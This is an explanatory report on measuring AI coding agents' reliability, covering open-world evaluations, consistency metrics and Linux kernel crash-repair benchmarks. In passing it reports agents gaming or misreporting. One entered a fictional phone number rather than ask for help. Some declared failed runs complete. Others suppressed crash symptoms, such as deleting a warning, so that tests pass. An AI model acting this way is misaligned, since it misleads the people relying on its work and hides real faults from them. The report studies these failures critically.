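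The last possibility is that the owner mistakes a workaround for a fix. A commenter on Slashdot describes a bug report that arrived with an AI-written patch. The software made a call to check whether it needed to carry out a certain step, and the call failed on the reporter's machine. The patch made the software ignore all errors from the call and skip the step. The reporter's machine happened not to need the step, so the fault looked fixed, but the software would have silently skipped it on a machine that did need it. The story comes from one anonymous comment, but the mistake is common, and people make it too. Auld's 2024 patch to the Intel driver silenced a failing check and passed review, and the error in it caused Torvalds's black screen.

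The owner can tell a workaround from a cure by testing a prediction about a new situation, as Brown did with the single 4 GB module. In the commenter's example, that would mean running the patched software on a machine where the step is needed.

### The argument for studying single attempts

Despite these objections, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single attempt is worth recording. It grants that critics can easily dismiss such experiments as unscientific because they have a sample of one and no standard procedure. But it argues that close study of a small number of long, realistic tasks can reveal abilities that large automated tests miss.

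They place evaluations on a scale with five steps. At the simple end are single questions with fixed answers. Open-ended chat comes next, then tasks for agents that a program grades by outcome alone, then similar tasks in which researchers also read the agent's logs. Open-world evaluations are at the far end. Five criteria distinguish them, and no single one is decisive:

- The agent works in a real setting, with live services or users, instead of a sealed test environment.
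- The task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on one another.
- There is one task, or a handful.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test.
- The evaluators judge the result mainly by studying the logs in depth.

Brown's repair nearly meets these criteria. It was a single task on a real motherboard, it would have taken Brown weeks by hand, and a person helped. It does not meet the criterion for logs. Its purpose also differed, since Brown and Torvalds wanted a working computer. Kapoor and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Anthropic used agents to find security holes in the Firefox browser. They count such work as an evaluation only if somebody documents the agent's part in it systematically and publicly.

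They argue against relying on benchmarks, the large sets of automatically graded tasks, partly because benchmarks can overstate ability. A task precise enough for a program to grade is also precise enough for developers to train on. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful attempts, and the training tasks increasingly resemble the tests. Harbor, a widely used evaluation platform, is also a training platform. Test questions also leak into training data, and graders can miss what matters. Many code changes that pass the tests of SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark, would not satisfy the people who maintain the software.

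Benchmarks can also understate ability for practical reasons. An agent that could finish a task may fail because a website shows it a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out) or because it exceeds a limit on requests. In a test with hundreds of tasks, nobody can step in each time. Cost is another limit. In one open-world experiment, agents from Anthropic wrote a C compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, for about $20,000. Repeating that several hundred times would be too expensive, so benchmark tasks have to be smaller and cheaper than the tasks that show an agent at its best.

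Both points apply to computer repair. An automated grader would probably have recorded Brown's repair as a failure, because the first image left the board dead, which would have ended the test. With a person to revive the board, Claude Code found its mistake and succeeded. The argument is weaker when it is hard to decide which obstacles are incidental. The chip programmer's failure to detect the BIOS chip clearly was. But the faulty first image was the agent's own mistake, and so was the AI's verdict that Torvalds's bug was unsolvable. An evaluator who classed either as incidental would be excusing part of what the test is meant to measure.

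Kapoor and colleagues say they want to find the "upper bound" of what agents can do. Strictly, one success gives a lower bound on that limit, because the best an agent can do must be at least that good. They treat such a success as an early warning, assuming that what is possible today under favourable conditions may soon be widespread. That has often been true of AI in recent years, but a single success does not prove it.

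### An app in the App Store

In the first experiment of their CRUX project, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They kept the programming easy because they wanted to test whether the agent could get through the bureaucracy of publishing: signing certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy on a public web page, compliance forms and Apple's review.

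The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in a harness called OpenClaw on a virtual Mac, with administrator rights and control of the screen. It had its own email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. Setting this up took about eight hours of work and $50, and two trial runs before the real attempt exposed faults in the set-up. The team told the agent that it was being evaluated and that avoidable requests for help would count against it. They argue that telling it this does little harm to a test of ability, because an agent that completes the task has shown that it can, whether or not it knew about the test.

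The agent needed 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later, and it went on sale. The run cost about $1,000. The app and its submission accounted for $25, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to wake every five minutes and check whether Apple had answered. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, moved these checks to smaller sub-agents and shortened its notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

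People intervened five times. In the essay version of the paper, Kapoor and colleagues attribute four interventions to Apple's rules or to their own set-up. Apple blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs such as two-factor authentication. A person had to log in to the developer account, restart OpenClaw after a crash, and approve the app's release. The fifth intervention was the agent's fault, because it could not find credentials that the team had already given it. It asked for help, and after a team member suggested reusing the credentials, it found a stored key that let it continue.

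Kapoor and colleagues describe this as a failure of memory management rather than a gap in ability. That reading is generous, because keeping track of things over ten days is a large part of doing such a job alone.

The agent's other error is more worrying, and the count omits it. Apple's form asked for a telephone number, which the agent didn't have. It entered a number reserved for use in fiction instead of asking for a real one. Nobody noticed until the team studied the logs, and Apple approved the app anyway. The team suspects that its own instructions contributed, since they gave the agent a reason to avoid asking. The same could happen in a repair if the owner judges agents by how seldom they ask for help, because an agent that guesses a voltage setting would then be rated above one that asks.

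Apple's approval was also a low bar for quality. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and one of its store screenshots has formatting errors. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment did not test how the agent would handle a rejection.

This is one success in one attempt, so it gives the same interval for the success rate, 2.5% to 100%, as any other single success. It is still better evidence than most case reports, because the team chose the task and the criterion for success before the run and has published the logs. Kapoor and colleagues also plan to run such evaluations regularly and to announce their plans, which makes a failure harder to leave unreported.

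The reports acknowledge several limits. The runs are hard for others to reproduce exactly, and the results cannot rank one model above another, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. Judging the outcome takes an expert's time. The logs of a long task can reach hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), so anyone reading them will miss things. When people are allowed to intervene, it is harder to separate what the agent did from what they did for it. An agent with internet access may also look up a solution instead of working it out, and because more solutions become available every month, results from the same test a year later are not directly comparable.

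They say that a one-off success may show that something is feasible without showing much about how the agent would usually do. Where possible, they want evaluators to add a measure that accounts for effort, such as successes per dollar or pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The agent that repairs 10% of faults has a pass@20 of 88%, and anyone who quotes the 88% should also quote the 10%.

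### Two repairs against six recommendations

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations based on their own experiment and ten earlier ones. Almost every earlier evaluation they surveyed lacked at least one important element, such as public logs or a record of interventions. The Torvalds and Brown reports have similar gaps.

| Recommendation | Torvalds | Brown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State which ability the test measures and what a success would imply | No; the message explains a kernel fix | Partly; the post asks "Can Claude fix a BIOS bug?" |
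| Record when, why and how people intervened | Partly; he pushed several times, wording and timing unknown | Mostly; first prompt in full, later messages in summary |
| Analyse and publish the logs | No | No |
| Monitor the agent during the run | Torvalds followed the debugging output; extent unknown | No monitoring described |
| Do trial runs first | None reported | None before the first image; simulation before the second |
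| Report the cost | 24 patches and 18 boots, no time or money | Working times, no money |

The first recommendation comes from a public dispute over Anthropic's C compiler. Admirers saw months of expert work done in days, while critics pointed out that the compiler failed to compile a standard beginner's program without extra configuration. Both were right, because the experiment tested whether agents could work productively for a long time and the critics were judging a product. Readers can misunderstand each other about Torvalds's bug in the same way, because "AI fixed a kernel bug" may refer to the grunt work, the diagnosis or the whole repair. His note supports only the first with any confidence.

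The missing logs weaken these reports the most. Torvalds's log would show how much of the diagnosis was his own and whether the AI had good reasons for giving up. Brown's would show whether Claude Code searched the web for the BIOS fault during its first half hour. Torvalds also doesn't name the model, so nobody could repeat his session even approximately.

Monitoring would probably have changed little in Brown's first half hour, when Claude Code was working on a copy of the BIOS and could not harm anything. The most useful time for a check was just before Brown wrote the first image to the chip. In the iOS experiment, the agent could act on the outside world at any moment, and Kapoor and colleagues recommend a second agent that watches the first and raises an alarm. They mention AI Village, a long-running experiment in which agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

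It would be unfair to fault either man for not measuring the agent's autonomy, since neither set out to do so. Torvalds owed the kernel's developers an explanation of the defect, and he gave them one that anybody with the right graphics card can check. The published change is better evidence of whether the repair is correct than any number of session logs.

Unlike the iOS experiment, Brown's case can also be tested repeatedly, because the BIOS file hasn't changed, the opening prompt is public, and the right answer is known. Someone could give the file and prompt to an agent twenty times, with web access switched off and a model trained before Brown's post appeared in August 2026, and count how often it finds the division. Each diagnosis would take about half an hour and would not put a motherboard at risk.

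## What repeated runs show about reliability

Researchers have run tests similar to the imagined twenty runs on Brown's BIOS file. When they give the same agent the same programming, office or customer-service task many times, the results often change from one run to the next.

### Why the same agent fails the second time

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory every run is identical.

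In practice, runs still differ. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to rounding. Computers round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). On a provider's servers, the order can depend on how many other requests arrive at the same time. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

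*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyzed 60,000 runs of coding agents on a programming benchmark. Runs of the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small differences led to different strategies. A model's score on the whole benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers counted.

In a repair, one early token might determine whether the agent reads the kernel log or reinstalls a driver. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test with business software, found the most variation on tasks that spanned several applications, because an early difference can grow with each extra decision. A long repair involves many such decisions. The laptop may also be different on a second run, since packages and settings from the first attempt stay in place unless the owner restores the disk.

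### At least once, or every time

Researchers report both pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k is *p*ᵏ. With a 70% success rate and three runs, pass@3 is 97% and pass^3 is 34%.

Published case reports resemble pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, because a single success is enough for someone to write a post. An owner who hands over a laptop needs reliability closer to what pass^k measures, which is success on all k attempts, unless the owner can check every result and undo the bad ones, as Brown can.

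The two imaginary agents from the first section, which each repair six faults out of ten, show how much the success rate leaves out. Suppose the erratic one has a 60% chance of repairing each fault.

| Agent | Success rate | pass@3 | pass^3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repairs the same six faults every time | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Has a 60% chance on each fault | 60% | 94% | 22% |

The erratic agent would produce more success stories, because after three rounds it would have repaired nine of the ten faults at least once.

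Real agents fall somewhere between the two. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models twenty times each on 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its runs. It succeeded all twenty times on 47.5% of the tasks, whereas a 66.5% chance on every task would have produced that result on only about 0.03% of them (0.665²⁰). Its average success rate on the rest works out at about 36%. Opus 5 was therefore dependable on nearly half the tasks and unreliable on the others, but a user with a new task would not know which kind it was.

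The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B was closer to the erratic agent. It succeeded in 51.7% of its runs and solved 89% of the tasks at least once, but only 11% all twenty times.

### Twelve measures in four groups

Pass^k does not measure whether an agent warns its user or what it breaks when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues use a broader idea of reliability, borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They divide reliability into four dimensions and assess it with twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. They published a first version of their paper in February 2026 and the final version at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026.

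| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of one task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether they use them in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady the cost and time are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
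| Robustness | Environment | The same, when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same, when the instructions have different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether 80% confidence goes with 80% success |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
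| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers calculate (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and average the result over all tasks. A task the agent completes in half its runs scores 0. At *p* = 0.7 the score is 0.4², or 0.16, and at *p* = 1 it is 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because (−1)² is 1. The score measures only how alike the outcomes are, so it means little without the success rate.

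A model can have more consistent outcomes than another while solving far fewer tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page gives scores for GAIA, one of the study's two benchmarks. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, solves 12.9% of the tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.84. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, solves 62.8% and has an outcome consistency of 0.60, so Haiku's higher consistency is not a good reason to choose it for a repair.

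The study used five runs per task, which slightly raises the scores of erratic agents. Five runs can't split evenly, so an agent with a true 50% chance on every task would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the first version of the paper had a mistake in this formula, which scored every task with mixed results as zero. The researchers corrected it after readers noticed. Consistency figures of 30% to 75% from that version still circulate but are out of date.

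### What 15 models did

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds. Nearly half of its 50 airline tasks had errors, so the researchers used only the 26 that others had verified.

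Besides the five ordinary runs, each agent received five rewordings of every task, with typos and abbreviations like those real users write. In other runs, the test software changed the format of the data or made 20% of tool calls go wrong, for example with a timeout. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, checked the logs for broken rules and judged their severity.

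The main finding is that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely changed on GAIA. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy in Princeton's table ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

GPT-5.2 and its successor, GPT-5.5, show the pattern on τ-bench. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that GPT-5.2 solved 60.3% of the tasks with an outcome consistency of 0.80. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% and 0.83 for GPT-5.5. The 0.03 difference in consistency could easily be due to chance, since there were only 26 tasks.

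The dimensions did not move together:

- Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Their use of time and computing power was erratic, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models know more ways to attack a problem.
- Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the instructions had different wording.
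- Calibration improved clearly. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, and in some recent models it got worse.
- Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

### How far to trust the comparison

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and this affects the headline result. Robustness was already high for the oldest models, so a third of the score had little room to rise. Consistency can fall as an agent improves. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its consistency score on that task drops from 1 to 0.

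In the overall score, predictability is measured only by the Brier score, which depends on accuracy. An agent that claims 90% confidence on every task scores 0.35 if it solves 20% of them and 0.83 if it solves 80%, even though it is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. Some of the gain in reliability may therefore reflect higher accuracy.

These objections make the single number hard to interpret, but they leave intact the narrower finding that recent models still often succeed on one run and fail on the next, which does not depend on that number. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts the measures for banks and similar firms but keeps them separate and has testers set a minimum for each before the runs begin. This approach would also suit computer repairs, because consistency does not make up for deleting a home directory.

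The good results with failing tools also come from a much milder test than a laptop whose Wi-Fi driver has crashed. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues publish, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about one fault in ten would remain after these retries, so the agent would see an error in roughly 2% of calls. Their description says instead that the agent may retry, in which case it would see more errors.

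A more general objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable, so measuring reliability separately would be pointless. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that never fails, but reply that no current agent is close. In *New Paper*, an essay about the first version of their paper, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also list reasons why they could be wrong. Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but that is not necessarily slow, and a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt that progress will be linear, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

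### Newer models

The newest models in the study date from spring 2026, and the researchers ran them in simple harnesses instead of Codex or Claude Code. In later tests, stronger models still show a gap between succeeding once and succeeding repeatedly.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (November 2026) ran agents five times on engineering tasks in unfamiliar code. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra earned full marks about equally often, in 26.6% and 23.4% of their runs, but their successes were spread differently across the tasks.

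| Model | Tasks with full marks at least once | Tasks with full marks all five times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 15 |

If the pattern carries over to repairs, an owner with a spare machine and time to check several attempts would do better with Opus 5.5, while somebody with one laptop and one chance would prefer Astra. A steady average can hide large variation on individual tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 varied the most from run to run on individual tasks but had the steadiest overall score of all the models, because its good and bad luck cancelled out.

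In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 of 87 tasks had at least one success in five runs, but only 12 had a success in every run. When models were compared on the same 50 tasks, results varied between runs on 18% of tasks for the most consistent model and 46% for the least consistent.

Sometimes, however, the main problem is that an agent never solves a task, rather than that its results vary between runs. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared clean tasks with versions that added hazards to the agent's surroundings. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the clean tasks at the first attempt, but only 44% of those with combined hazards, even with four attempts. All 13 models with repeated runs lost more tasks by never solving them, which running the agent again does not fix, than by solving them only sometimes.

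None of these tests involves repairing a computer. Li and colleagues include internal IT support, but their example is an employee who needs access to an application, and the agent uses prepared tools on a simulated system. The agents' failures are still relevant, because commands often fail during a repair. On average, about 80% of the failures came from agents that did not recover from a tool error, a failed lookup or an unmet condition, and some agents carried on as if the step had worked.

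### The four dimensions on an owner's laptop

For a repair, consistency means that a second run on the same fault reaches the same diagnosis. Outcome consistency records only whether each run succeeded, so it misses differences in diagnosis. The two reports on the IdeaPad's Wi-Fi arrived at the same setting but attributed the fault to different components, and a pass-or-fail test would count both as successes. An owner can easily check a diagnosis by restoring the machine's original state, starting a new session and asking the agent to diagnose the fault without changing anything. If the two diagnoses disagree, at least one is wrong or incomplete. Agreement is weaker evidence, because an agent can make the same mistake twice.

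A robust agent makes the same repair whether the user reports "Wi-Fi dead after sleep" or "no internet when I open the lid". Rewording tasks hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading has little effect, while a GAIA agent on the open web may run a completely different search. Repairing a laptop is more like searching the open web in this respect. The researchers' rewordings all kept the facts intact, so the tests don't cover misleading complaints.

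A predictable agent warns the owner when it is unsure, but an agent can be well calibrated without doing this. One that repairs 70% of faults and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, yet it gives the same warning for a missing keyboard shortcut as for a dying motherboard. Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence ratings separate the faults it will repair from those it won't, and a score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 scored 0.57 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72, which is useful but far from dependable. Agents that aren't asked for a rating may give no warning. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study of ten models in Claude Code in which three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. Those models are now old, and newer ones may report their failures more accurately.

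Safety means that a failed repair leaves the owner's data intact. The study's safety score multiplies the share of runs with a violation by the average severity and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that breaks a minor rule (severity 0.25) in 8% of runs scores 0.98, the same as an agent that wipes the home directory (severity 1) in 2% of runs. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because averages hide rare disasters, but their safety score is also an average. An owner would learn more from a list of the worst things that happened and how often each occurred.

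Even that list would miss the rarest accidents. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 runs, and an error that occurs once in a thousand runs has only about a 12% chance of appearing among them. OpenAI called its file deletions extremely rare, so a test of this size would probably have missed them.

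## Tests on Linux kernel crashes

The controlled tests closest to driver repair use faults in the Linux kernel, whose source code includes most of the drivers on a Linux computer. Researchers give the agent a kernel that crashes, and the agent has to write a patch that stops the crash.

### How a crash becomes a test

Syzkaller is a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of semi-random inputs to find ones that make it fail. Its inputs are short sequences of system calls, which programs use to have the kernel do things like open a file or send data. When a sequence reaches kernel code that earlier ones missed, Syzkaller keeps it and tries variations. A Google service called Syzbot runs Syzkaller continuously on current kernels. After a crash, Syzbot stores the kernel's version and settings, the crash report and usually a reproducer, a small program that triggers the crash again.

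To build a benchmark, researchers usually pick a bug that developers have already fixed and restore the kernel to its state before the fix. The agent gets the crash report and the source code, which has more than 20 million lines in over 50,000 files. Test software compiles the patched kernel, boots it in a virtual machine and runs the reproducer, typically for ten minutes. If the kernel doesn't crash, the patch counts as a success, although at this stage it is only a plausible patch.

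The crash report shows where the kernel failed, which is seldom where the defect is. *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (Bai and Zhang, 2026) compares crash and repair locations for 4,986 Syzbot bugs. Developers changed the crashing function in only 3.1% of cases, and another part of the same file in 77.5%. In one case, the warning came from kcov, a tool that records which kernel code has run, but the defect was in the code for NFC, the short-range radio used for contactless payment. The NFC code left a loop without switching kcov off.

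### kGym, CrashFixer and kAgent

The first of these benchmarks, kGym, appeared in 2024 with 279 Syzkaller bugs. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (Shehada, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives its success rates with models such as GPT-4 as 0.72% (2 bugs) unaided and 5.38% (15 bugs) when the models were given the file or files that the developers had changed in their own fix. This help narrows the search from 50,000 files to one or a few, but it does not reveal the function or the cause.

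These low scores were partly due to formatting errors. When Shehada and colleagues repeated kGym's method, more than half of the patches could not be applied to the source code, often because the model got the line numbers wrong. They then let GPT-4o return whole corrected functions instead of patches, and its success rate rose from 2.8% to 10.5%.

*KAGENT* (Mathai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), published at ICML, is a revised version of a paper posted in 2025 under the project's earlier name, CrashFixer. It describes an agent that writes several explanations of a crash and selects the one that best fits the evidence. The agent then writes patches based on that explanation, discards those that do not compile and tests the most consistent one in a virtual machine. If the kernel still crashes, the agent uses the result in its next round. It makes four separate attempts of up to four rounds each.

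On the 117 bugs with the shortest source files, kGym's method stopped 10 crashes. A simple loop of editing, compiling and testing stopped 42, and the full kAgent method stopped about 58. Replacing Gemini 1.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the last figure to about 77. The largest single gain came from letting the model test a patch and try again.

Shehada and colleagues report a 65.6% success rate for CrashFixer at $21.62 per bug, again with the correct file supplied. The price is an average for the 117 bugs with short files, so bugs with longer files probably cost more. Mathai and colleagues report 54.5% when the agent has to choose the file itself from those in the crash report. This figure may be too high, because they give 142 as both the number of single-file bugs for which the agent identified the right file and the number it repaired without help. It is unlikely that every correct choice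 led to a repair.

Shehada and colleagues built a simpler agent that stopped 43.4% of 143 crashes with GPT-5 Thinking, at $0.18 per bug. They gave it the earlier code change that had introduced the bug, but did not tell it which file to edit. An existing tool can find that change automatically about three quarters of the time. With GPT-4o, supplying the change raised the success rate only from 17.5% to 21.7%.

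Shehada and colleagues also tested patches more strictly, running the reproducer in 26 virtual machines where kGym had used one. About a third of the bugs in the new set had reproducers that did not always trigger the crash. If a reproducer crashes the unpatched kernel in one run out of five, a useless patch has an 80% chance of passing one run but only a 0.3% chance of passing all 26 (0.8²⁶). Under the stricter test, kGym's success rate with help fell from 5.38% to 1.4%. Some of the drop may come from the different selection of bugs, since 1.4% of 143 is only two.

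### Plausible patches and correct ones

Both teams also read some of the patches that had stopped a crash and compared them with the developers' fixes. (Mathai and colleagues reserve the word "plausible" for patches equivalent to the developers' fix, which is narrower than the usual meaning.)

| Patches read | Equivalent to the developers' fix | Helpful but imperfect | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
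| 79 by kAgent, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26 | 12 | 41 |
| 31 by Shehada and colleagues' agents, with GPT-4o | 10 | 7 | 14 |

In total, 55 of the 110 patches were wrong, although the two teams defined the categories slightly differently. One wrong patch was for a crash that began with a warning in the kernel's code. kAgent deleted the warning, while the developers added the missing case that had led to it.

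A patch can also differ from the developers' fix and still be right. Syzkaller found a crash in the driver for Wacom drawing tablets that occurred when a device reported a packet length of zero. The driver tried to calculate a buffer size from this length and failed. A kernel developer proposed rejecting the device during registration, with the error code for "no such device". kAgent's patch put the same check in the function that creates the buffer and returned the error code for "invalid argument". Either change stops the driver from using the zero length, and kAgent's explanation of the cause matched the developers' discussion.

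### Live-kBench

*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, first released in February 2026) applies this kind of comparison to many more patches. It presents Live-kBench, a benchmark that collects new Syzbot bugs every week. The first edition has 534 bugs, reported between April 2024 and December 2025. The researchers tried to reproduce each crash up to five times and left out the unreliable ones. A patch had to survive 25 runs of the reproducer.

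| Agent | Model | Crashes stopped | Patches matching the developers' fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.2% | 19.9% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Gemini 3 Pro | 75.0% | 15.3% |
| SWE-agent | Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5% | 15.9% |
| OpenHands | Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9% | 14.7% |

In the paper's main result, Claude Opus 4.5 with one agent stopped 74% of crashes on the first attempt, with about 20% matching patches. A comparison of three agents, all using Gemini 3 Pro, found little difference between them. "First attempt" means the first patch the agent submitted. An agent could compile and test its work before submitting, and mini-SWE-agent did so 1.8 times per bug on average. Both models are now about a year old, so current agents would probably stop more crashes.

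Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each patch matched the developers' fix. It compared the two nine times, and five votes decided the verdict. The structure and logic had to be identical, but details such as variable names could differ. On 79 patches that people had already classified, the judge agreed with them on 71, wrongly accepted three and wrongly rejected five.

By this standard, kAgent's Wacom patch would probably fail. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the match rate as a lower bound on the share of correct patches and the crash rate as an upper bound. For Opus 4.5, the true share is between 20% and 74%. If the proportions from the 79 kAgent patches still held, about 24% of all attempts would produce a fix equivalent to the developers', and about 36% would at least address the right cause. These estimates are rough because the proportions come from an older model and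 different bugs.

Many of the non-matching patches suppress the symptom. Some return early so that the faulty code never runs. Others replace a bad value with a valid one and report no error. A third kind stops the crash but leaves related data inconsistent.

Huang and colleagues also measured what agents gain from testing their own patches. Mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro stopped 58.1% of crashes without this feedback and 75.0% with it, but the match rate rose only from 15.0% to 15.3%. The judge may have missed some correct patches with a different structure, but the agent also got no better at choosing the files and functions that the developers had changed. The researchers conclude that some of the extra successes are suppressed crashes. A test that checks only whether the kernel still crashes can't distinguish a repair from a bypass.

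Telling mini-SWE-agent which files to change reduced the share of crashes it stopped from 75.0% to 69.4%, but raised its match rate from 15.3% to 17.2%. Presumably the agent could no longer silence a crash as easily by changing some other file.

Bai and Zhang gave a Claude-based agent information about similar past bugs and reviewers' objections to earlier patches. The agent repaired one of six recent bugs without guidance, four with this information, and five in the best setup, which added advice from a specially trained model. The developers' own fixes for these bugs had needed at least two versions, so the bugs were probably harder than average. Six bugs are too few to measure the size of the improvement.

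### Fixes from before the training cutoff

A model may have seen the developers' fix during training. To check for this, Huang and colleagues split their bugs by fix date at January 2025, the published training cutoff of Gemini 3 Pro. Developers had fixed 218 bugs by then and fixed 316 afterwards. Each bug got ten runs.

| Result with Gemini 3 Pro | Fixed before the cutoff | Fixed after the cutoff |
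| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes stopped, average run | 77.8% | 72.9% |
| Matching patches, average run | 16.7% | 13.6% |
| Bugs with a matching patch in at least one of ten runs | 33.0% | 26.3% |

The paper's statement that agents do up to 25% better on older bugs refers to the relative difference in the last row, where the figures are 33.0% for older bugs and 26.3% for newer ones, a gap of about 7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did better on older bugs, with a match rate of 13.3% compared with 11.3% on newer ones.

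Memorised fixes would produce this pattern. A model that remembers a fix will tend to write the same one, so the match rate should benefit more than the crash rate, and in relative terms it did. The older and newer bugs were also similar in the size of their fixes and the parts of the kernel involved. However, the 7-point difference could still be due to chance, since with 218 and 316 bugs its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 15 points. The results for Claude add little independent support because they come from the same bugs.

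Even if memorisation accounts for the whole difference, it explains only a small part of the agents' success. Gemini 3 Pro still stopped 73% of the crashes from bugs that developers fixed after the cutoff. It cannot have memorised those fixes, although it may have learned from similar ones. This result makes it less likely that successes like Brown's BIOS repair depend on recalling a published answer, but does not rule that out in any single case.

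### AI-assisted fixes in the released kernel

Kernel developers now receive many AI-assisted fixes. When Linus Torvalds announced the second test version of Linux 7.4 on 8 November 2026, he wrote that "much of this was driven by various AI fixes", according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026). He gave no percentage and did not say which patches he meant. Tom's Hardware changed "much" to "most" in its headline, *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*.

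It is also unclear what counts as an AI fix, because the term can cover a bug that an AI found and a person repaired. In August, Torvalds attributed the growing number of fixes to reviews by AI tools. People were still writing and submitting the patches, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026).

From January to October 2026, the kernel's guidelines called for contributors to mark AI-assisted changes with an "Assisted-by" tag. In July, a developer on the kernel mailing list counted 706 tagged changes in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of all changes, and complained that many people ignored the rule. In the next development cycle, the share was about 10%. The maintainers then dropped the tag because it was not a reliable signal.

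*Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) counts fixes to kernel code more than six months old. The paper is a draft, and Claude did the analysis and wrote nearly all of the text. Between July and September 2026, a tag declaring AI help appeared on 2,457 of 8,183 such fixes (30%), up from six of 2,395 in the last quarter of 2025. The share in drivers was 29%. These figures understate the use of AI, but they overstate how many of the tagged fixes AI wrote, because the tag also covers finding or reviewing a bug.

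There seem to be no published figures on how many AI-written patches maintainers reject or later revert. Beale's data contain only accepted changes. Even a count of unanswered AI-written patches would need to be compared with the figure for patches written by people, many of which also get no reply. *Learning From Developers* (2026) sampled a hundred discussions a year from the kernel's memory-management mailing list, and in every year for a decade more than half of the patches went unanswered.

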